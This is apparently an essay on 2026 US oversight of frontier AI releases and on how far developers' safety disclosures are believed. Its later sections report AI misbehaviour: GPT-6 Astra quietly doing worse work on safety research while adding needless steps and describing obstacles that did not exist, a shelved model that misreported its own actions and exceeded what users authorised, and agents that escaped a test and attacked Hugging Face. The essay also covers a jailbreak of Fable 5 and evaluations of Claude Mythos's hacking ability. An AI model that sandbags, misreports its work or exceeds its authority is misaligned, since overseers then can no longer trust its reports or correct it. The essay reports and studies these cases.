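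The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. From what the company had seen, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It had revealed a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release one, because all safeguards in use have similar weaknesses.

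That is one side's account, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. But for weeks before the launch, the company had voluntarily let the US government and others try to break the same safeguards. It still got no warning of the order, and its rivals could conclude that cooperating would not get them a warning either.

On 26 June the government allowed a partial exception, and access to the models returned from 1 July. The shutdown had lasted 19 days.

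### GPT-5.6

OpenAI agreed to a government request, not an order, to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, and kept the model restricted for two weeks. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) notes that nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. De Mooy sees no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

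### Why the companies complied so quickly

Anthropic thought the June order was unfair and unfounded but complied the same day. In the compliance condition, a low opinion of the order should reduce d, the felt duty to obey, though Anthropic accepted that the directive was legal. The other terms were large enough to make it comply anyway. A company that kept serving foreign users after receiving a letter addressed to it would certainly be caught, so p was close to 100%. F was also large, because wilful violations of American export controls can bring prison sentences as well as fines.

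Compliance was also expensive. A hypothetical company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a fifth of it from the suspended models, would lose about $520 million in revenue over a 19-day suspension. The federal government could impose that loss with one letter, and it is 520 times the largest fine under SB 53.

Going to court would not have helped Anthropic much. In its Pentagon case, the California court took 17 days to grant provisional relief, and the court in Washington took four weeks to refuse it. Even at the California court's speed, a suit filed on the day of the letter would have restored the models only two days before the government did. Judges might also have been reluctant to overrule an urgent national security claim. In April the Washington court had sided with the government after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference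 in wartime procurement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

OpenAI had to guess what would happen if it refused. Anthropic's June statement refers to GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's comparable model, so OpenAI probably made its decision about GPT-5.6 after seeing what had happened to its rival. Agreeing cost it two weeks of restricted sales. Suppose refusing would lead, with probability q, to an order that kept the model off the market for L days. Counting only lost days, it should agree if

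q × L > 14

If OpenAI expected such an order to last 19 days, it should agree only if the chance of an order was above 74%. If it feared a 90-day shutdown, a 16% chance would be enough. Anthropic's letter apparently gave no defined way to get the models reinstated, so a cautious company had to plan for a long shutdown. Vague rules therefore made the government's request more persuasive than a fixed, published 19-day penalty would have.

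The developers also depend on the government in ways that a nursing home or a chemical plant does not. Officials buy their models, grant the security clearances needed for classified work, and now help choose which customers get a new model first, so a company that wins a case against one agency still has to deal with the others. Anthropic told the court in Washington that the Pentagon's designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

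### What did compliance cost the government?

Forced compliance could make developers less willing to cooperate later, but their visible behaviour shows little sign of this. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House accord in September. On 3 December they met officials again to set dates for internal controls and audits, according to CNA. Officials had already concluded that weaknesses AI companies had recently found in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat, and this view was repeated at the meeting.

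A frightened company might do all of these things as readily as a trusting one. A company that finds a weakness in cryptography also has an interest in warning the government, since it would face terrible publicity if criminals used the weakness first. The better test is whether developers now tell officials less about ambiguous flaws in unreleased models, but the public cannot observe this. The June episode gave developers a reason to share less. If a minor jailbreak can lead to a recall, they face a higher k, the expected harm from handing over information, when they describe one to a federal tester.

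Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts, but it does not appear to have sued over the June letter, which it called a "misunderstanding". The docket in Washington lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief, in their personal capacities. Neither company appears on that docket under its own name, although four technology trade associations do. This fits the reluctance to criticise the White House that industry representatives described in June.

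The companies asked for a different kind of regulation. In its statement protesting the June order, Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI published its proposal for mandatory federal testing ten days before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The Decoder suggests a commercial motive as well, since cheap Chinese models might not pass mandatory reviews. Still, a company can want more law because it distrusts officials' discretion.

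Foreign customers had the most to worry about, because the order named them as the people to cut off. De Mooy writes that every organisation building on these models learned without warning that a government decision could switch off a critical supplier. If a foreign hospital group would lose $1 million for each day without its model, and puts the chance of another 19-day shutdown at 10% a year, its expected loss is $1.9 million a year. A backup that costs less than that would be worth buying. An open-weight model on the group's own computers would be a natural choice, because the government could not turn it off by writing to an American company. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many foreign customers have changed suppliers since the order. If many did adopt such backups, the government would gradually lose the influence that made its order so effective.

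### Seven pages that nobody will release

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act a week later and sued on 1 September. The suit also sought the framework's legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

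The government answered on 30 October. It had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A draft of an executive order from 24 May is the only record the government offered on the framework's legal authority.
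- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model.

The earliest of those messages is from 25 June, so officials were already approving customers under the framework five weeks before it was finished.

The government says that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage" to national security. It also cites commercial confidentiality, the privacy of presidential and legal advice, and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. No court appears to have ruled on these claims. The framework apparently remained unpublished in early December. The dates the companies agreed to on 3 December concern the separate accord.

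The public is also learning less about federal testing in general. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, CAISI (since renamed) has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties with the president could bring more money and influence to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress its findings.

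### Should the rules be secret?

There is a good case for some secrecy. If the NSA published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks the agency worries about most. A list of trusted partners would tell criminals which companies had access to an unreleased model and might be worth breaking into. The government's refusal to release the partner lists also protects developers who fear leaks, since officials say they compiled them from the companies' confidential customer lists.

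The case for speed is also reasonable. Writing a regulation in the ordinary way can take a year or more, and developers now release important new models every few months. If a model could help strangers break into hospital computer systems, officials would have to act before a public consultation could finish. Not all of the order's critics dispute this. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses.

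She objects that officials have kept the rules secret as well as the tests. Companies can't tell whether a model will need a review without knowing the threshold, or show that a decision was mistaken without being given reasons. A company then gains more from a good relationship with the White House than from a safe model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this a "de facto" licensing system, although the order says it creates no licence.

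De Mooy proposes that the government publish its thresholds and keep its test methods classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. A company selling encryption software could look up the key length at which controls applied, while the government kept secret which codes it could break. The table compares her main proposals with what the public knows about the present system.

| Question | Public knowledge in early December 2026 | De Mooy's proposal |
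|---|---|---|
| Which models need a review? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Publish the abilities that trigger a review and the standard of evidence |
| How long can it last? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Set a maximum, then allow release unless officials invoke a specific legal power |
| Who gets early access? | No published criteria | Publish the criteria |
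| How can a developer object? | No published procedure | Give written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | No published commitment | Release yearly statistics and announce any restriction promptly |

The comparison with encryption is imperfect because anyone can check a key length, while hacking ability has no agreed unit. Computing power is easier to measure, and De Mooy suggests using it as a first screen, though she acknowledges that developers can make a model much more capable after its main training without crossing a computing threshold. A threshold could instead describe an ability in words, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does for hacking. Developers could then run their own tests and make a good guess about whether a model meets the description, though they would still have to rely on the NSA for the answer. Officials would keep some discretion,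 but much less than they have now.

These changes might not have prevented the events of June. The government withdrew Anthropic's models through export controls, and a published framework would not limit that power. Congress or the Commerce Department would also need to set rules for urgent orders. The government could keep its technical evidence secret and still state in an emergency letter which law it was relying on, when the order would expire and what the company had to fix to have the withdrawal lifted.

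## Are developers' own safety disclosures believed?

Officials ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models over a flaw, and in June 2026 the company could not persuade them that the flaw was minor. Safety claims about any release can meet the same doubt, because outsiders get most of their information about a model's safety from the company that sells it. A disclosure law can make that company publish more, but this does little good if readers take it for advertising.

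People may doubt a developer's statements, such as a claim in a system card that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, or its promises, such as a pledge in a safety framework to hold back any model that can. An independent test can often settle a dispute about a statement, but nobody can test a promise until keeping it would cost the company money.

### Polls of the public

In the largest recent poll, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025 for the AI developer Anthropic (2026). AI companies came last among the institutions people trusted to make decisions about AI. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing that result, which makes it more believable.

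Pew Research Center repeated its confidence questions in February 2026 and published the answers in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). It surveyed 5,119 adults, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) on 18 and 19 June, while Anthropic's models were still off the market. It asked whom they would trust more, if they had to pick, to determine whether "the model" was safe.

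| Pollster | What it measured | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust to make decisions about the development and use of AI | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
| Pew Research Center | "Not too much" or no confidence | In the government to regulate AI effectively 67%, in companies to develop and use it responsibly 59% |
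| Verasight | Whom people trust more to judge the model's safety | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |

Pew's respondents had less confidence in the government than in companies, while the other two polls showed the opposite. The wording probably explains some of the difference. Pew's question about the government mostly measures doubts about its competence. Verasight asked people to choose who should do the judging, and many would rather have a mediocre official judge a product than the company that made it.

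Trust in the government also depends on who runs it. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Distrust of companies changed less, rising six points among Democrats and falling seven among Republicans. A federal office that vouched for a developer's safety report would therefore persuade different people under different presidents.

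Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Only 9% of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies by favouring established players and blocking competition. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53% saying the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Gallup (2026) similarly found that young adults had become more sceptical of how businesses use AI.

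Yet 89% of the same respondents wanted a law requiring companies to publish the safety test results of their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent evaluators to review these systems before release. People apparently want to see the results even when they doubt the company's motives, perhaps because they expect a legal duty to make the results more honest or expect somebody else to check them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to companies' self-assessment, and even to direct government testing.

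None of the three polls asked people whether they believed a particular safety report. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same claim and changing only the named source. Zhang (2026), in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes one such experiment, with 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. Each person spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about a risk from AI. Zhang randomly attributed the post to one of six sources, including scientists, the government and AI companies, and then measured how credible people found it. The dataset description gives the design but not the results. With two types of risk and six sources, each version had only about 53 readers, so the experiment could miss a modest difference between a company and a scientist. The posts were also all warnings, and people may judge a company's reassurances differently.

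### Grades from specialists

Specialists have time to read system cards and safety frameworks closely. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven academics and policy experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

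| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | F |
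| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" means a company's readiness for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Every company got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety, so the panel did not simply reward openness.

The risk assessment grades are the closest to a judgment of system cards, because they cover the tests that a company ran on its current flagship model. The panel considered whether outside experts had reviewed the tests and whether the company had explained its elicitation, meaning the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. If testers ask a model once for help with a cyberattack and give up when it refuses, their report could truthfully record that the model failed the task, although a determined attacker might succeed on the fiftieth try. No company scored above C+ for risk assessment.

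These grades rate a company's practices as the company describes them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to treat official reports as truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also can't easily tell a company with poor safety from one with good safety that publishes little. The grades are therefore too generous to companies that exaggerate and too harsh on those that keep good work secret.

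The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's views. One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still report its test results honestly. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the poor grades in the previous edition on a lack of regulation.

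### Promises to pause

The panel was especially critical of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Reviewers accused the companies of changing the standards they had set for themselves and said this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

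A reader could believe every test result in Anthropic's system cards and still doubt that the company would stop. This doubt has a firm basis because anyone can compare an old framework with a new one, although Zhu found that companies often don't announce changes clearly.

The companies can reasonably argue that if one careful developer stops alone, a less careful rival may take the lead and the world may be no safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the pause would happen only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

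A conditional pledge like this may well be more honest than the ones it replaced. It is also very hard to break because its conditions may never arise, so outsiders have little chance to learn whether the company keeps its word. If the companies now think that pausing unilaterally was never sensible, readers also have some reason to discount the next unconditional promise.

Some promises are difficult even for the company to check. Anthropic limits the military use of Claude, but when its CEO, Dario Amodei, was asked about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he did not know how the military had used it. He said the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Even someone who trusted Amodei completely would need another source to confirm his account.

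### "Our model is safe"

People doubt developers' safety claims because calling a model safe probably increases its sales, and customers can rarely check whether it is safe. Buyers doubt a car dealer's praise of a used car for the same reasons.

Several American states have taken these doubts to court. Florida alleges that OpenAI ignored expert warnings, put growth ahead of safety and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). California also calls some of the company's safety statements misleading. Both states allege that OpenAI's statements were untrue when it made them.

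The specialists on the safety index made the milder complaint that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match how the companies did business or which laws they supported. This mismatch makes the leaders' statements a poor guide to what their companies will do. It doesn't prove that the leaders are insincere, because a company can oppose a safety bill for good reasons.

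### "Our model is dangerous"

A warning from a developer looks more believable at first, because few companies frighten customers on purpose. Sceptics have two explanations for why an AI company might do so.

Developers' warnings about AI can be read as advertising. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that calling AI dangerous implies that only a few companies can be trusted to build it, which is a good message for investors. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 while its CEO, Dario Amodei, was warning that AI could eliminate huge numbers of white-collar jobs. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described such warnings as part fundraising, part self-justification and probably a little ego.

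The warnings also hurt AI companies commercially. Only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll that Axios cites, and several AI executives said privately that they feared a movement to ban the technology. Paul Keary, who runs a consultancy for executives, said some executives consider the warnings a sign of real concern. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei denies that the warnings are the main cause of public hostility. He blames a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies and governments, and says the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

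The other explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its interests, such as duties that start-ups can't easily afford. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described a "doomer industrial complex" pursuing regulatory capture through "fearmongering".

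Both explanations are about motive, but a self-interested warning can still be true, and outsiders can sometimes check it against evidence. In April 2026 a government laboratory had a chance to do this with an AI company's warning.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave only a limited group of companies access to it. It described the model as exceptionally good at finding security flaws that people had overlooked, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. A summary by the Future of Life Institute says that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance for as little as $50 a run.

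The announcement was consistent with both sceptical explanations. It advertised an ability that no competitor was known to have, and it could encourage governments to restrict other companies' models. Withholding the model cost Anthropic sales, which is some evidence that it was sincere, but a company might also limit access because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone. The White House later raised this concern about service to government customers, and Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power.

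Much of the published scepticism concerned how large an advance Claude Mythos was. In *Mythos or mirage*, a cybersecurity article from Airbus, Jowers (2026) complained of "the usual industry fanfare" and urged security staff to look past the marketing to the practical burdens of using the model. UC Today asked, in *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, whether Mythos was a new class of system or in line with other recent models. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments decided amid the disagreement that they needed independent verification.

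The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and had been running hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with older ones. It used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and cyber ranges, in which it has to attack a whole simulated network. The main range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

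The results appear in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*:

- Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag attempts. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.
- It finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.
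- It failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result shows little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The more important result is that Mythos could finish the attack at all.

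The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, because its test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. Help Net Security reported this as a finding that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, but the institute hadn't tested Mythos on one. A sceptic who relied on the article would have wrongly believed that the institute had found a weakness in the model.

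A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In February the institute had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, though the institute didn't know whether the jump would last.

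These tests supported Anthropic's central claim that Mythos was a significant advance in hacking. They did not check its claim about thousands of unknown flaws, because the institute tested the model on systems the institute had built. GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, so Anthropic's warning was more useful as information about the industry's direction than as an advertisement for Mythos.

### Officials who changed their minds

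A year before Mythos, the Trump administration openly dismissed safety warnings. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up an atmosphere of fear. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the federal AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

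By early May 2026, Platformer was reporting a very different attitude in the administration. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, mainly on security grounds. Officials were discussing government reviews of new models before release, an idea close to the Biden-era policy that Trump had revoked. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Platformer's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but his account of the proposed reviews comes from the New York Times.

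| | Before Mythos | After Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI | Sacks called them fearmongering | The government treated the model as a national security risk |
| Testing before release | Trump revoked Biden's testing order | Officials planned reviews, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access |
| Wider access to powerful models | Vance warned that excessive rules could kill the industry | The White House opposed giving Mythos to 70 more companies |

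This shows that officials came to believe in the danger, but they may not have trusted Anthropic. The Pentagon was still defending its labeling of the company as a supply chain risk while other officials tried to get agencies access to Mythos. The government could judge the model by using it, so it didn't have to take Anthropic's word. The restrictions might also have been meant to pressure a company the administration disliked, although officials later asked OpenAI to limit a model too.

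In June Anthropic had to argue that the added safeguards on Fable 5, a successor to Mythos, were good enough. Officials who had accepted its warning that Mythos was dangerous were not persuaded. A successful warning can therefore make a later reassurance harder to believe. Safety is also harder to confirm than danger, because one successful attack proves that a model can do harm, but the next attack could still work after a hundred have failed.

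### Is safety language a way to avoid regulation?

Vance and Sacks accused AI companies of using safety to get more regulation, whereas Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use it to get less. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between two ways of reducing a law's burden. Avoidance means acting so that the law doesn't apply or is harder to enforce. Change means influencing what the law will be, traditionally by lobbying.

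One example of avoidance comes from data protection. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertising with purchases in shops. The companies said the method protected customers' privacy, but it also gave them an argument that privacy law did not cover the exchange, because neither company could see the other's personal data.

AI developers describe their model tests as rigorous when they want people to rely on voluntary commitments. Anthropic has said that its tests provide "strong evidence" of a model's abilities, and OpenAI has called its tests "science-backed". But both have described the science of testing as "nascent" when discussing regulation. In his response to California's SB 1047, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

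On this account, the tests are good enough to make a voluntary system look responsible but too immature to write into law, so the sensible policy always seems to be funding more research. Yew and Judge warn that government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute could end up reassuring the public about a system that companies control. They note that the institute often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether a company acted on them.

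Yew and Judge argue that safety measures can help a company resist a law, whatever their makers intend. They don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying. Their argument is hard to refute because almost any voluntary precaution could have this effect.

The first part of the best reply is that the two descriptions of testing are compatible. A smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for no reason is still a good enough reason to check the kitchen, but a city would be unwise to fine people every time one sounded. Similarly, a developer can use an imperfect test to decide when to add safeguards and still object to a law that fixes the test in place for years.

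Second, some companies now ask for binding rules. Anthropic has proposed mandatory independent testing of frontier models and government power to block or recall dangerous ones, and OpenAI has asked for mandatory federal testing. A company that used safety language only to keep regulation voluntary would have no reason to ask for them. The complaint about secrecy is also weaker because the AI Security Institute published test results for Mythos that helped to justify government restrictions on the model.

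These proposals revive the accusation of regulatory capture. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* answered it during the 2023 Bletchley Park summit by pointing out that even challengers to the largest companies were asking the government to intervene. The two accusations can both be partly right, because a mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws could spare large developers some burdens and still be expensive for a start-up.

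A company's response to a specific bill that would cost it money is better evidence than its general support for safety or regulation. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's federal proposal has become law, so neither company has yet had to delay a model under a federal rule it asked for.

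## What makes a safety disclosure believable?

A careless developer can call its model safe as easily as a careful one. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in markets where sellers know more than buyers. They found that how believable a seller's claim is depends largely on whether anyone can check it and what the seller would lose by making a false one.

### Claims that nobody can check

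Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies messages that cost nothing to send and that the audience can't verify, which economists call cheap talk. In the paper's model, the speaker knows something the audience doesn't and wants a slightly different reaction from the one the audience would have if it knew the truth.

Suppose a model's true risk could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Officials want precautions that match the risk, while the developer, which has to pay for them, wants precautions suited to a risk 0.1 lower. If officials believed exact figures, the developer would understate the risk. Officials would expect this and adjust the figures upward, the developer would understate further, and soon officials could learn nothing about the risk from exact figures.

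Officials can still believe a less precise message. In Crawford and Sobel's model, this developer can credibly say only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. Officials who hear "low" prepare for the average of everything below 0.7, which is 0.35, and officials who hear "high" prepare for 0.85. At a true risk of exactly 0.7, the developer wants precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85. It prefers 0.35 when the risk is lower and 0.85 when the risk is higher, so it has no reason to lie. But officials still can't tell a harmless model from one with a risk of 0.6. If the developer wanted precautions 0.25 lower than officials did, officials would have no reason to believe anything it said.

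Distrust of government can widen this gap. A developer that expects officials to overreact to bad news has more reason to play it down, so officials should believe less of what the developer tells them.

### When silence is bad news

When others can check what a company publishes, the company can't get away with lying, but it can still stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers in 1981, that readers should then assume the worst about a silent company.

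Suppose four developers have each measured how often their model succeeds at a set of cyberattacks. The rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Customers prefer a low rate. They know the four rates but not which developer has which.

| Companies still silent | What customers assume about each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% | 25% | The companies with 10% and 20% |
| 30% and 40% | 35% | The company with 30% |
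| 40% | 40% | Nobody |

Each company that publishes makes the others' silence look worse. Economists call this unravelling. Eventually customers know all four figures, even though no law required anyone to publish.

Unravelling stops early if publishing does companies enough harm. Suppose the lawsuits and lost secrets that follow publication hurt a company as much as looking 8 points worse. The company with 10% still publishes, which raises the average of the silent companies to 30%, and then the company with 20% publishes too. The company with 30% would look only 5 points better by publishing, so it stays silent, and customers can't distinguish it from the company with 40%.

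A company's silence is also weaker evidence of a bad result if the company might have nothing to report. A New York employer that has posted no bias audit online may be exempt from the law, and a developer that has published no result may not have run the test. A developer that expects a bad result even has a reason not to run it. If the law requires the test, a developer can no longer excuse its silence by saying it didn't run one.

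Readers also have to notice what a developer leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin paid people to play a disclosure game in a laboratory. Players with bad numbers usually hid them, as the theory predicts, but the players guessing the hidden numbers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high. Someone reading a long system card could easily miss that a test from the previous model's card is missing. A standard form would help because readers would notice an empty box more easily than a missing paragraph.

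### OpenAI shelves a model

A developer can also try to show that it is careful by doing something expensive. The economist Michael Spence explained when this works in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see an applicant's ability directly, so they use signs such as a degree. A degree can be evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, but only if able people find it easier to get. Similarly, an expensive act by a developer is evidence of care only if a careless developer would have been less willing to do it.

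In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it described its own actions inaccurately.

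OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news broke just before OpenAI's developer conference, that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it had to convince investors that its business was growing fast while assuring governments that its models were not too dangerous. Jackson still expected people to dismiss the announcement as hype.

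Suppose delaying a model's release would cost a company $300 million and earn it a reputation for caution worth $200 million. A company that cared only about money would release the model. One that also valued preventing harm to other people at $150 million would delay, so outsiders could tell the two apart. But if releasing the model would also bring $150 million in lawsuits and lost customers, both companies would delay, and the decision would reveal much less.

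OpenAI was probably closer to the second case. Several attorneys general were already investigating it over agents that had escaped a test, so releasing a model that tended to exceed its authority would have been legally risky. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI may also have been doing ordinary quality control. It planned to build later versions from the same base model, so it lost time but not the whole investment.

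Outsiders could see that OpenAI had not released the model, but they had to take its word for the test results. OpenAI's pauses in training are even harder to check. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it stopped some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and held back certain larger runs for longer while it raised its safety and security requirements. Quality control is a less likely motive here, because customers would not have noticed if training had continued, but this also means they could not confirm that it stopped.

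Two months before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI took another misbehaving model offline, one that only its staff could use. According to *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger TheZvi, the company published a candid report but kept it off its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotion. A company that wanted hype would be unlikely to give up its largest audience.

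### An embarrassing report

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had already released, did worse work on safety research without telling the researchers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the report, dates the first signs to 20 August. Staff complained that the model added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and described obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher using it to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then progressed quickly after switching to another model.

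OpenAI tested the complaint with pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but OpenAI changed the names in the code, the comments and the documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. It then counted how many items on a hidden list the model completed. Astra completed 16% of the items in the capability version and 10% in the safety version. OpenAI recalculated the gap after leaving out cases that might explain it:

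| Cases left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also cases where the model's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also cases where that reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The pattern suggests that Astra was uneasy about some safety tasks, such as training another model to evade monitoring, and did them badly instead of refusing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, though the company couldn't rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

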